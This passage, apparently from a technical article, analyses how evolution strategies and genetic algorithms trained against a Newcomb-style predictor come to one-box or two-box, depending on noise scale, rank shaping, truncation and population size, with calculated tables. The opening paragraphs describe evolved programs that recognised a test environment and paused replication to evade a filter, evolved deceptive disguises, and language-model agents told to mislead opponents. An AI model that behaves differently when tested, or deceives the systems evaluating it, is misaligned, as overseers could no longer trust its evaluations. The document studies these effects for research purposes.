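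No published experiment appears to show zeroth-order search finding a policy that two-boxes but leads a Newcomb predictor to predict one-boxing. The nearest evidence comes from digital evolution, where programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop organisms from evolving faster replication. The system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised them.

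Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some fast replicators passed the test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the real environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The test resembles a predictor that runs a copy of the candidate, and the organisms evolved to exploit first a systematic error in it and then its randomness. However, the test screened organisms for replication speed and did not set a prize based on a forecast choice.

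*From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2013) evolved digital hunters alongside poisonous and edible prey. Some of the edible prey could run an instruction that changed which kind they appeared to be. When the poison was harmful enough, the hunters evolved to avoid prey that looked poisonous, and edible prey evolved to look poisonous. Many still used the disguise when it worked only 25% of the time. The share doing so was 28% and 39% higher than with a perfect disguise at the two highest poison levels, but 17% to 29% lower at three lower levels. However, the disguise was a ready-made instruction, whereas a parameter search would have to find its own way to mislead a predictor.

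Deliberate attempts at deception gained less in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study. Agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code, and the researchers told some of the agents to mislead their opponents when it helped. Only these agents used feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The agents wrote and revised their programs by reasoning over ten rounds, which gave them far less opportunity to find a predictor's blind spots than scoring thousands of candidates would.

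## Choosing the noise scale

The noise scale σ determines how much an evolution strategy's candidates differ, and so whether a predictor responds to them differently. With a small σ, the scores follow the local slope of the return, but random variation between episodes can hide the small differences between them. With a large σ, some candidates are far enough from the centre of the search to draw a different prediction. But the search then maximises the average return over a wide region, and the policy at the centre of the region with the highest average can itself be poor.

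For a choice between two actions, a network usually makes q a logistic function of some number θ:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at θ = 0. With the predictor that fills the box with probability q, and prizes of 10 and 5, the calculated difference in average return between candidates at θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1 is 0.25. A search needs about 4,000 episodes of each to tell them apart at two standard errors. Candidates at −1 and 1 differ by 2.3, so the search needs only about 37 episodes of each. Because the return 5 + 5q rises with θ everywhere, the choice of σ only affects how quickly the search finds the direction and cannot reverse it.

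Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, work out the trade for problems where the outcome's distribution depends on the decision. Suppose a search moves each of d parameters up and down by c and averages m noisy scores at each point. The expected squared error of its gradient estimate is then at most

3ds² / (2c²m) + 3dM²c² / 4

where s² is the variance of one score and M limits how fast the gradient can change. As in Chen and Huang's bound, a smaller step increases the first term, which comes from noise, and reduces the second. The two are equal when c⁴ = 2s²/(mM²), so the best step halves when the number of repeats rises sixteenfold. In the example above, this gives a step of about 4 with one episode per score, 1.3 with 100 episodes and 0.4 with 10,000. The formula comes from a worst-case bound, so these are rough guides. It also requires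 a finite M, which rules out a predictor with a sharp cut-off.

### A predictor with a cut-off

Suppose the predictor fills the box only when q is above one half, with B = 1000 and A = 1. Since q passes one half at θ = 0, the smoothed return has the gradient

(B/σ) φ(θ/σ) − A · (average slope of q)

where φ is the normal density. The first term is the prize multiplied by the density of candidates at the cut-off. The second is the sure prize that a candidate gives up by one-boxing more often, averaged over the candidates.

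The search in the table starts at θ = −1, where q is about 0.27. All the figures are calculated, not taken from training runs. The last column gives the q at which the average update is zero once the search has crossed the cut-off.

| σ | Slope of the smoothed return at θ = −1 | Candidates above the cut-off | Mirrored pairs needed for a 95% chance that one gets a full box | q where the search settles |
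|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.20 | Practically none | Out of reach | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | −0.19 | 3 in 10 million | 5.2 million | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | +0.34 | 3 in 100,000 | 47,000 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | +108 | 2.3% | 65 | 0.89 |
| 1 | +242 | 16% | 8 | 0.99 |

Between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.25 the slope changes sign, so the expected first update switches from favouring two-boxing to favouring one-boxing. At σ = 0.25, however, a real population would probably still learn to two-box. The positive slope there comes entirely from rare candidates that find a full box and score very highly, and a population of 30 contains one in only about 1 generation in 1,050. In all the other generations, the candidates differ only in how often they take the sure prize, so θ falls, which makes full boxes rarer still. With 30 candidates, a step size of 0.01 and the mean score subtracted, a run has only about a 3% chance of ever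 including a candidate with a full box, so nearly every run ends in two-boxing. At σ = 0.5, half of all generations include such a candidate.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) analyses the same difficulty for language models that score a point for each correct answer. If a share t of mirrored pairs tie, all N pairs tie with probability t^N, and the update contains no information. Cho and Han measured t before training by scoring 200 pairs at σ = 0.001 on school mathematics problems. For three Qwen2.5 models and four batch sizes, two to five pairs were enough for a 95% chance that at least one would not tie. The table applies their calculation to the cut-off, where both members of nearly every pair get the same prediction at small σ, so many more pairs are needed.

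Cho and Han also point out that the smoothed return is smooth even when the reward jumps. This holds for the average over infinitely many candidates, so it doesn't help when a finite population has no candidates near the jump.

Methods that differentiate the return miss the cut-off at every σ. The predictor's response is flat on both sides of the jump, so its derivative is zero for every candidate, and averaging the derivatives leaves only the pull towards two-boxing. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of bias in simulated physical systems, where contact between objects causes jumps, and proposes mixing derivative-based and score-based estimates. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier way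 of detecting jumps needed many samples and separate tuning for each task, and offers a lighter test with a single setting. But a test based on sampled returns still needs samples on both sides of the jump.

### How firmly the policy commits

As with the threshold predictor described earlier, an evolution strategy settles some way above the cut-off, because any candidate below it loses the prize of 1000. The search stops where the risk of losing the 1000 balances the gain from taking the sure prize more often.

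For every σ in the table, the centre stops between 4.2 and 4.5 noise scales above the cut-off, measured in θ. This margin depends on the prizes. With prizes of 10 and 5, it would be about two noise scales at σ = 0.5, and the search would settle near q = 0.74.

Lowering σ late in training to refine a policy weakens the commitment here. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the settling point from 0.89 to 0.61. The training score rises slightly while this happens, because the policy collects the sure prize more often. A version that adapts σ to raise the average score would also shrink σ here, and q would drift towards one half.

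A finite population will not stay exactly at these points. At the settling point for σ = 0.5, only about 1 candidate in 90,000 falls below the cut-off, so with a population of 30, an empty box occurs about once in 3,000 generations. Between these events q drifts lower, and then one very bad score can push it sharply back up.

### Robustness to perturbation

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this preference for a safety margin in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They first compared evolution strategies with finite differences on artificial two-parameter landscapes. In one, which resembles the cut-off problem, a flat stretch of zero reward separates the start from a better region. With σ = 0.18, the evolution strategy crossed this gap because some of its candidates already scored well on the far side. Finite differences and an evolution strategy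 with a smaller σ stopped at the edge. Finite differences also crossed when given momentum, which keeps a search moving in its recent direction. But in a control landscape with nothing beyond the edge, momentum carried the search into the empty region, while the evolution strategy with the larger σ stayed where the reward was high.

Another landscape shows the problem with a large σ. Reward rises towards the middle, except in a small hole at the centre, where it is zero. At σ = 0.16, the search put its centre in the hole, because most of the candidates then landed on the high ground around it. A developer who deployed that centre would get one of the worst policies in the area. At σ = 0.04, the search kept most of its candidates out of the hole, and at σ = 0.002 it followed the edge, much as finite differences did.

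In the experiment with larger networks mentioned earlier, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The evolution strategy used σ = 0.02, and the genetic algorithm needed a much smaller σ of 0.00224 to train at all. For each method, they took ten networks that scored about 6,000, made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each, and ran every copy for 100 episodes. They measured robustness as the median return of the copies divided by the return of the original network. Qiu and colleagues describe this experiment as a comparison with finite differences, but those appear only in the small landscapes.

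At σ = 0.02, networks from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm's networks remained less robust even when the perturbations were no larger than those used in its training. This is good evidence that σ shapes which parameters a search selects. The experiment did not involve a predictor, and Lehman and colleagues leave open whether networks that tolerate changes to their parameters also tolerate other changes, such as new opponents.

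A preference for robustness favours commitments only when they occupy a wide region of parameter space. Suppose a predictor puts 10 in a box only if the policy's parameters are within 0.1 of one particular value, while a second box always holds 5. Policies in and around this band one-box, so those just outside it earn nothing. With the search centred on the middle of the band, the candidates average 6.8 at σ = 0.1 but only 3.8 at σ = 0.2. A broad region of two-boxers elsewhere averages 5 at either value. The larger σ therefore makes two-boxing look better, although the policy in the middle of the band would earn 10.

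### Noise scales for language models

In their arithmetic puzzle experiment, Qiu and colleagues used σ = 0.001, a population of 30 and a step size of 0.0005 for all seven models, but tuned each reinforcement learning run separately. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test puzzles.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning run | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
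| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The noise applies to every parameter at once, so even a small σ can put a candidate far from the centre. The distance is about σ√d, where d is the number of parameters. With σ = 0.001 and seven billion parameters, it is about 84.

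In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers and tried noise scales of σ = 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015. At 0.001, the mean reward was 0.889 and the model's divergence from its original behaviour was 0.274. At 0.0015, the reward rose to 0.919, but the divergence nearly tripled to 0.813. They do not include 0.0005 in their list of settings that averaged above 0.85. Because they set the step size to half of σ each time, it is unclear how much of the difference came from wider exploration and how much from longer steps.

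The evolution strategy never gamed this reward, whereas reinforcement learning sometimes did, by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an exploit scores badly on average when neighbouring policies don't share it. If so, a larger σ should also discourage policies that mislead a Newcomb predictor, but only if the misleading feature of their weights doesn't survive perturbation.

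Because the candidates are deterministic, the return in Newcomb's problem would jump whenever a change in the weights flipped the answer to a prompt. Even a predictor that responds smoothly to q then acts like a cut-off predictor. Averaging each candidate's score over many wordings of the problem makes the jumps smaller. With 100 wordings and prizes of 10 and 5, one changed answer moves the average score by 0.05.

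### When every candidate is worse than the centre

A σ that produces some candidates better than the centre seems a natural choice. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) measured how often random perturbations of pretrained Qwen2.5 models at σ = 0.005 beat the original by a given margin. The share rose steadily with model size. Most of these better candidates improved on one task and got worse at others, so a candidate that handles a predictor well may have lost other abilities.

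But Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a search can keep improving its centre even when almost no candidates beat it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on the arithmetic task, using Qiu and colleagues' settings and all 800 training problems in every evaluation. Many candidates beat the centre early on. Partway through the 500 iterations, the share that did so fell to about zero, yet the centre kept improving. With smaller noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025, more candidates beat the centre, but the search made much less progress.

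For example, suppose the centre solves 80% of the puzzles and the candidates solve between 69% and 71%. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations of the same σ all have nearly the same length, so they all do similar damage, about ten points here. The differences of a point or so between candidates still indicate which directions are better. The update weights the directions by these differences and takes a much shorter step than the perturbations, which avoids most of the damage.

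Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 directions at several distances from the centre. Directions that did relatively well at a large σ also tended to do so at a small one, though the correlation was weaker between distances that were further apart. In another run, they moved the model towards only the best of the 30 candidates, with the step scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average.

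In their model of the search, the best noise scale is

σ* = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

where s² is the variance of the noise in the scores and tr(Q²) adds up the squared curvature of the return in all directions. The noise here is mostly fine roughness in the reward, since their models answer deterministically. As in Hikima and Takeda's formula, σ depends only weakly on noise, and sixteen times the variance merely doubles it. At the best σ, the average candidate can be far below the centre. If 100 directions are equally curved and the slope is weak, it is about five standard deviations below.

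A generation in which no candidate beats the centre is therefore poor evidence that commitment doesn't increase the return. Detecting a predictor's response requires comparing candidates that received different predictions. A low return may come from either an empty box or damage to the model, and logging each prediction separately from the return makes it possible to tell which.

The result doesn't help the search at σ = 0.25 in the cut-off example, because Dailey and colleagues' model assumes a smoothly curved return, where every candidate provides a little information about the slope. When the return has a cut-off, candidates on one side provide no information about the prize on the other.

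### Sweeping σ

A sweep can begin before any training, with updates switched off.

1. Choose noise scales that each double the last, over a range of at least tenfold. For a language model, 0.001 is a reasonable middle value.
2. Draw 200 random directions and score the mirrored pair for each at every σ. Using the same directions throughout means that differences between noise scales do not come from the draw.
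3. For every candidate, record the return, the prediction, how often it one-boxes, and its score on an ordinary task without a predictor. Record the same for the centre.
4. Work out the share of candidates whose prediction differs from the centre's. Multiply it by the population size N. A product of 3 gives about a 95% chance that a generation contains at least one such candidate.
5. Train briefly at each σ that passes, with several random seeds, the same number of episodes and the same step length. Start some runs from a one-boxing centre and some from a two-boxing one.
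6. Repeat the measurements around the final centres, because the best σ can change during training.

The fourth step matters most for a predictor with a threshold. If the predictor responds smoothly, nearly every candidate gets a slightly different fill probability, so the spread of those probabilities is more informative than the share of candidates whose probability differs. If none of the 400 candidates changes a threshold predictor's response, the true share that would change it is probably below 0.75%. With a population of 30, at most about one generation in five would then include such a candidate.

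The effect of σ on step length depends on the update rule. Qiu and colleagues standardise the scores and do not divide by σ, so the length of their update hardly depends on σ. In the rule of Salimans and colleagues, changing σ can change the step length.

The noise scale probably doesn't need fine adjustment. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* reports average accuracies of 48.1%, 50.3%, 49.4% and 48.8% at noise scales of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, compared with 46.2% without perturbation. But that method updates the model with derivatives, and its tests involved no predictor. In the cut-off example, raising the noise scale from 0.25 to 0.5 changes the likely outcome.

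| Sign | Likely problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate in a generation gets the same prediction | σ too small to reach the cut-off | Double σ and measure the share again |
| Scoring the same candidates twice gives unrelated rankings | σ too small for the noise in the scores | Raise σ or average more episodes |
| The final policy sits just above the predictor's threshold | σ too small at the end of training | Perturb the final policy and count the empty boxes |
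| Rankings at σ and at half of σ are unrelated, although each repeats reliably | σ too large for the local slope | Lower σ |
| The centre scores far below its candidates' average | σ too large, with the centre in a hole or on the wrong side of a cut-off | Score the centre alone before deploying it |
| Most candidates fail the ordinary task completely | σ large enough to break the model | Lower σ until their scores differ again |

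Scoring the centre adds only one evaluation per generation and can expose a large error in the reported return. In the cut-off example with σ = 0.5, the candidates around a centre at θ = −0.1 average about 421, because 42% of them find a full box. The centre itself finds an empty box and earns 0.52.

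## Genetic algorithms, ranking and population size

A genetic algorithm doesn't maintain an average policy that could be deployed untested by mistake, but its result depends heavily on how it ranks candidates. The highest single scores can belong to policies that the predictor predicted incorrectly.

The genetic algorithm that Petroski Such and colleagues used to train game-playing networks is deliberately simple:

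1. Create N networks with random weights.
2. Run each one for one or more episodes and record its total reward.
3. Sort the networks by score and keep the top T as parents.
4. Make each child by picking a parent at random, copying it and adding Gaussian noise to every weight.
5. Add an unchanged copy of the best network, called the elite, and return to step 2.

The third step is truncation selection, which keeps a fraction f = T/N. Many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents, but this one does not.

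| Task | Population | Parents | Fraction kept | Episodes per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1 |
| Simulated humanoid | 12,500 | 625 | 5% | 5 |
| Maze seen from above | 20,000 | 61 | 0.3% | 1 |

The maze has no randomness, so one episode is enough to score a network. Atari scores are noisy, and a lucky episode could make a mediocre network the elite, so Petroski Such and colleagues ran the top ten networks in each generation for 30 more episodes and chose the one with the highest average. They selected the other parents by their scores in a single episode.

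After a billion frames of play, the genetic algorithm had the best score on 3 of 13 Atari games. DQN and the evolution strategy also led on three each, and the policy-gradient method A3C led on four. On the humanoid task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and did slightly worse.

### Four possible scores

Suppose every candidate always takes the same action and plays Newcomb's problem once, against a predictor that judges each candidate separately with accuracy α. There are only four possible scores. From highest to lowest, they are:

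| Score | Who gets it | How often that type gets it |
|---|---|---|
| B + A | Two-boxers the predictor misjudged | 1 − α |
| B | One-boxers it judged correctly | α |
| A | Two-boxers it judged correctly | α |
| 0 | One-boxers it misjudged | 1 − α |

The order is the same whenever B is larger than A, so a search that uses only the order treats a prize of $1,000,000 the same as one of $1,001. The results below on ranking and truncation are calculated from this table, not measured in training runs. They assume a large population unless a size is stated.

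### Ranking changes the goal

Salimans and colleagues replaced candidates' returns with their ranks before each update. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes how the search scores all the candidates, sorts them, converts their positions to numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies each candidate's noise by its number instead of its return. Ranking makes the update independent of the scale of the rewards, reduces the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to fall into a poor local optimum early on. In Newcomb's problem, though, the outlier may be the large prize, in which case ranking reduces the prize's influence on the update.

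A one-boxer outscores a two-boxer in a single episode only if the predictor is right about both of them, which has probability α². If it is wrong about either, the two-boxer scores higher. Rank shaping therefore favours one-boxing only if α² is more than one half, or α > 0.707, regardless of the stakes. A one-boxer's expected rank exceeds a two-boxer's by (α² − ½) times the population size, whatever the mix of the two types.

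With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, one-boxing has the higher average return whenever the predictor's accuracy α exceeds 0.5005. But at α = 0.6, a one-boxer beats a two-boxer in only 36% of single-episode comparisons, so ranking favours two-boxing. Ranking can also wrongly favour one-boxing. With prizes of 10 and 5 and α = 0.73, two-boxers average 7.7 and one-boxers 7.3, but one-boxers win 53% of the comparisons.

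Averaging several episodes before ranking makes the ranking depend partly on the size of the prizes again. When A is far below B, a one-boxer needs more full boxes than the two-boxer to rank higher, because the two-boxer's sure prizes put it ahead in a tie. If each plays n episodes, the predictor makes 2n forecasts, and the one-boxer wins if more than n of them are right. With ten episodes each, the one-boxer needs at least 11 correct forecasts out of 20, which is more likely than not once α exceeds about 0.525.

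| Episodes averaged per candidate | Accuracy above which ranks favour one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 0.548 |
| 10 | 0.525 |
| 30 | 0.508 |
| 100 | 0.502 |

This table applies when n sure prizes are worth less than one full box. With prizes of 10 and 5, that is true only for a single episode. With more episodes, the threshold rises towards 0.75, where the average returns are equal.

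### Policies that randomise

The 0.707 figure comes from comparing committed one-boxers with committed two-boxers. Candidates in an evolution strategy may instead randomise, with nearly the same q. If the predictor doesn't have their random seeds, small increases in q improve a candidate's rank only when

2α − 1 > φ² + (1 − φ)²

where φ is the chance that the box is full. The left side is how quickly a higher q fills the box. The right side is the chance that two similar candidates find their boxes in the same state, in which case whichever one takes the extra prize wins.

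The right side is always at least one half, so ranking can favour one-boxing here only if α is above 0.75. At α = 0.9, ranking raises q from any starting point between about 0.016 and 0.984, and q settles at the upper value. A search that starts below 0.016 ends in two-boxing. If the predictor instead forecasts each drawn action with accuracy α, the threshold is again 0.707 for every q.

### Ranks and the cut-off predictor

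Ranking can matter even when the scores contain no noise. If the return rises steadily with q, updates based on exact scores and on their ranks point the same way. They can differ with the cut-off predictor, for example when the prizes are 1000 and 1 and the search starts at θ = −1 with σ = 0.5. The few candidates that find a full box then score so highly that they pull the average raw-score update towards one-boxing.

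Candidates that find a full box rank hardly higher than the best two-boxers. In a generation of 30 with one full box, the candidate that found it ranks first, but the one that took the sure prize most often is only one place below. With ranks, the average update is upward only if the cut-off is within 0.83σ of the centre, so that at least a fifth of the candidates are already above it. From θ = −1, this requires σ of about 1.2 or more.

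The search also stops closer to the cut-off than it does with raw scores, because under ranking a loss of 1000 counts only as a fall of a few places. It settles 0.83 noise scales above the cut-off. At σ = 0.5 that is q = 0.60, compared with 0.89 for raw scores. A fifth of the candidates sampled around this point find an empty box.

### Standardising instead of ranking

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues normalise with z-scores, the standardised scores described earlier, where Salimans and colleagues used ranks. In *EA4LLM* (2025), which trains language models with evolutionary methods, the two options are

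z-score: (r − mean) / (standard deviation + 10⁻⁸)

rank: 2 · rank / (N − 1) − 1

where r is the return and ranks run from 0 to N − 1. The tiny constant prevents division by zero when all the returns are equal.

Z-scores divide every candidate's return by the same number, so they preserve the relative sizes of the differences. In the generation of 30 with one full box, the lucky candidate gets a z-score of about 5.4 and each of the others gets about −0.2. Under rank shaping, the lucky candidate gets 1 and the runner-up gets 0.93. With many candidates, z-scoring doesn't change the direction of the average update, so the accuracy needed for one-boxing stays at 0.5005, the threshold set by average returns. Changing one option from z-scores to ranks can therefore raise that threshold to 0.707.

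With very few candidates, however, z-scoring also discards information about how much is at stake. Cho and Han show that z-scoring two mirrored pairs always gives them equal and opposite weights, so a gap of $1,000 between the pairs would produce the same weights as a gap of $1,000,000.

They tested this on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, using school mathematics problems and a question-classification task. With two pairs per generation and z-scoring, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. With raw differences, none collapsed and five improved. The smallest model did not improve on mathematics because it was too weak at the task at the start. Raw differences shrink when there is little to learn, so the steps shrink too, whereas z-scoring turns a tiny difference into a full-sized step. The tasks were fixed and had no predictor, but the results are good evidence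 that normalisation can determine whether a very small population learns anything.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives 30 as the typical population size for z-scored fine-tuning. A population of that size keeps much of the information about relative stakes, but a single extreme score still inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the other members' weights.

### Keeping only the top few

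Truncation selection also uses only the order of the scores, keeping the top fraction f of candidates as parents. Let y be the two-boxers' share of the population. Misjudged two-boxers have the highest score and make up a fraction y(1 − α) of all candidates. If f is smaller than y(1 − α), every parent is a two-boxer.

If f is larger, the remaining places go to one-boxers who found a full box, until there are no more of them. Within this range, the parents include all the misjudged two-boxers and no others, so the two-boxers' share among the parents is

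y(1 − α) / f

Each generation multiplies their share by (1 − α)/f, as long as f lies between y(1 − α) and y(1 − α) + (1 − y)α.

Take 100 candidates split evenly, with α = 0.9. On average, 5 of the 50 two-boxers get B + A and 45 of the 50 one-boxers get B. Keeping the top 5 leaves only two-boxers. Keeping the top 20 gives 5 two-boxers and 15 one-boxers, so 75% of the parents one-box. The same predictor and the same scores lead to opposite dispositions, and the only difference is how many parents the search keeps. (The number of misjudged two-boxers varies by chance. With exactly 50 of each type, an average of 4.2 of the top 5 would be two-boxers.)

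Keeping a great many parents can reverse the result again. Once all the one-boxers with full boxes are in, further places go to two-boxers who scored A. Each generation then multiplies the one-boxers' share by α/f, which shrinks it if f is above α. Putting the ranges together, single-episode truncation favours one-boxing exactly when

1 − α < f < α

If the search keeps the top half of the population, it favors one-boxing for any predictor better than chance, even when the sure prize is large enough that two-boxing earns more on average. For example, with an uncertain prize of 10, a sure prize of 5 and a predictor accuracy of α = 0.6, the search favors one-boxers, who average 6, over two-boxers, who average 9.

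Keeping too few policies is the more common danger. If each policy is evaluated on one episode and only the top 2% are kept, as in the Atari experiments, one-boxing would spread only if the predictor were more than 98% accurate. With a predictor accuracy of α = 0.9 and a kept fraction of f = 0.05, two-boxers double their share each generation, so in a large population they can go from 1% to 100% in seven generations.

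Evaluating each policy over repeated episodes helps one-boxing spread, and the benefit grows quickly with the number of episodes, because a two-boxer gets the top score only if the predictor is wrong about it in every episode. The table gives the predictor accuracy needed for one-boxing to spread when n sure prizes together are worth less than one full box.

| Fraction kept | 1 episode | 2 episodes | 5 episodes |
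|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The humanoid settings, with a 5% cut and five episodes, would therefore select one-boxing at any accuracy above about 0.55.

Some evolution strategies also use truncation selection. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a design from the 1970s, scoring 798 candidates on one episode each, keeping the best μ and moving the centre to their weighted average. They tried values of μ from 10 to 400, found that the best value differed between games, and settled on 50. In 24 comparisons with their version of Salimans and colleagues' method on eight Atari games, this simpler method did significantly better in 9 and worse in 7. Both methods often found policies whose scores varied widely between episodes.

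The weights make selection much stricter than simply keeping 50 candidates out of 798. They fall off with the logarithm of the rank, so the top ten candidates carry half of the total weight. Suppose such a search faced Newcomb's problem at α = 0.95 with an even mix of types. About 20 of the 50 survivors would be misjudged two-boxers and 30 would be one-boxers. The two-boxers would hold the first 20 places and 76% of the weight, so the centre would move towards two-boxing even though most of the survivors one-box.

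### When a hard cut helps

With an accurate predictor, truncation selection can find commitments that other updates miss. In the cut-off problem, about 23 of 1,000 candidates sampled around θ = −1 with σ = 0.5 get a full box. A genetic algorithm that keeps the top 20 candidates takes all its parents from this group, whereas a rank-shaped evolution strategy with the same candidates moves towards two-boxing.

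Petroski Such and colleagues saw a related difference in their maze, where a narrow corridor led out of the first part. In 8 of 10 runs, the evolution strategy got stuck near a trap before the corridor. The genetic algorithm got through the corridor but stopped at a later dead end. They suggest that the evolution strategy failed to get through because it follows the average score of all its candidates, and most candidates in the corridor hit the walls, while the genetic algorithm needed only a few to get through.

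So a small f is useful when good policies are rare and their scores are reliable, but risky when the predictor is unreliable, because luck then also produces rare high scores. The calculation above gives a lower limit for f if the predictor's error rate is known; otherwise, repeats are safer.

### What a larger population improves

A larger population tries more directions, is more likely to include a rare candidate that changes the prediction, and is less likely to lose a disposition by chance. It also averages out luck in the overall update, though it does not make any single candidate's score more accurate.

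When two types are compared on raw scores, it hardly matters how a fixed number of episodes is divided among candidates, because 1,000 candidates with one episode each give the same precision as 100 candidates with ten each. When scores are ranked, the division decides the outcome. At α = 0.6 with the original prizes, ranking 1,000 candidates on one episode each will almost certainly push the search towards two-boxing, because one-boxers win only 36% of the comparisons. With 100 candidates and ten episodes each, one-boxers win 76%.

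Adding candidates only makes the search follow its selection rule more reliably. With 50 one-boxers and 50 two-boxers, one episode each and α = 0.6, the raw averages favour one-boxing about 98% of the time, and the average ranks favour two-boxing about 99% of the time. With ten times as many candidates, both results would be nearly certain, and the raw averages and ranks would still favour different choices.

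Increasing N while keeping T fixed can reverse the selection, because it lowers f. At α = 0.9, keeping 20 parents from 100 candidates halves the two-boxers' share each generation, but keeping 20 from 1,000 selects only two-boxers if the population starts evenly split. Anyone who enlarges the population to reduce noise should therefore increase the number of parents in proportion.

*Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that, on problems where candidates are strings of bits, evolutionary algorithms with only a moderate population can tolerate a great deal of noise without running more slowly. This doesn't establish the same robustness when the environment predicts the policy, because every mistake by the predictor favors two-boxers, either by raising a two-boxer's score or by lowering a one-boxer's. A larger population contains proportionally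 more of both kinds of mistake.

### Re-testing the best

Scoring every policy once and retesting only a shortlist of the leaders takes fewer evaluations than repeating every evaluation. The shortlist has to be longer than the expected number of misjudged two-boxers, Ny(1 − α), or it will contain only them.

The Atari procedure re-tests too few candidates to find a one-boxer. With 1,000 candidates evenly split and α = 0.9, about 50 misjudged two-boxers share the top score, so all ten re-tested candidates would be two-boxers. Running each for 30 more episodes would only select the luckiest of them. If a one-boxer did become the elite, it would probably keep that position in later re-tests, but it would be only one of 20 parents, so its disposition would persist in about 5% of the population without spreading.

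A better arrangement for 100 candidates at α = 0.9 is to shortlist 20, run each for ten fresh episodes and keep the best 5. The shortlist has about 5 two-boxers and 15 one-boxers. In the second round, one-boxers find about nine full boxes each and two-boxers about one, so the five parents will almost always be one-boxers. This takes 300 episodes in total, compared with 1,000 for testing everyone ten times. The fresh scores should replace the first ones because candidates reach the shortlist partly by luck.

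Antipov and Doerr (2024) make a serious case against re-testing in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*. They analyse a search with one parent and one child per step, where the child replaces the parent if its score is at least as high. The task is to find a string of n bits that are all ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips bits before scoring.

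Earlier work showed that a search that re-scores the parent at every comparison needs noise rates of order (log n)/n² or lower to finish in polynomial time. Antipov and Doerr prove that a search that keeps the parent's first score can finish in time proportional to n² even when a constant fraction of the evaluations are noisy. A falsely high score does limited harm because the search can soon find a child whose true score is as high, whereas each re-evaluation of the parent is another chance for noise to do damage.

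Their explanation also shows why the result doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. No one-boxer can earn B + A. If a two-boxing parent gets that score once and the search never re-tests it, only another mispredicted two-boxer can replace it, and the search can never return to one-boxing. If the search instead re-tests the parent for one episode at every comparison, a one-boxer beats a two-boxer with probability α². If mutations switch the disposition equally often in both directions, the parent then one-boxes about 81% of the time at α = 0.9.

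### Sharing random numbers

EA4LLM scores every candidate in a generation on the same random subset of the data, so that no candidate gets easier questions than another. Candidates can also share the same randomness in the predictor, but this has a surprising effect on their ranks.

Using the same random number to decide whether each candidate's box is filled makes average returns easier to compare, as shown earlier. In a single episode, however, it often leaves both candidates' boxes full or both empty, and the two-boxer wins by A. The one-boxer wins with probability 2α − 1, which is lower than the α² it gets with independent numbers, so the threshold for rank shaping rises from 0.707 to 0.75.

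Sharing the predictor's errors instead makes average returns noisier. But a one-boxer then wins a single-episode comparison whenever the predictor is right, which happens with probability α, so the threshold for α falls to 0.5.

The order reverses with ten episodes per candidate. The table shows the chance that a one-boxer outscores a two-boxer at α = 0.6 when A is far below B.

| What the candidates share | 1 episode | 10 episodes |
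|---|---|---|
| The number that decides whether each box is filled | 20% | 89% |
| Nothing | 36% | 76% |
| The predictor's errors | 60% | 63% |

Using the same number to fill every policy's box works best with repeated episodes, because the one-boxer needs only one episode in ten where its box is full and the two-boxer's is empty to outrank the two-boxer. Sharing the predictor's errors across policies is risky with truncation selection. An episode in which the predictor misjudges every policy ranks all the two-boxers above the one-boxers, and selection can then remove every one-boxer in a single generation.

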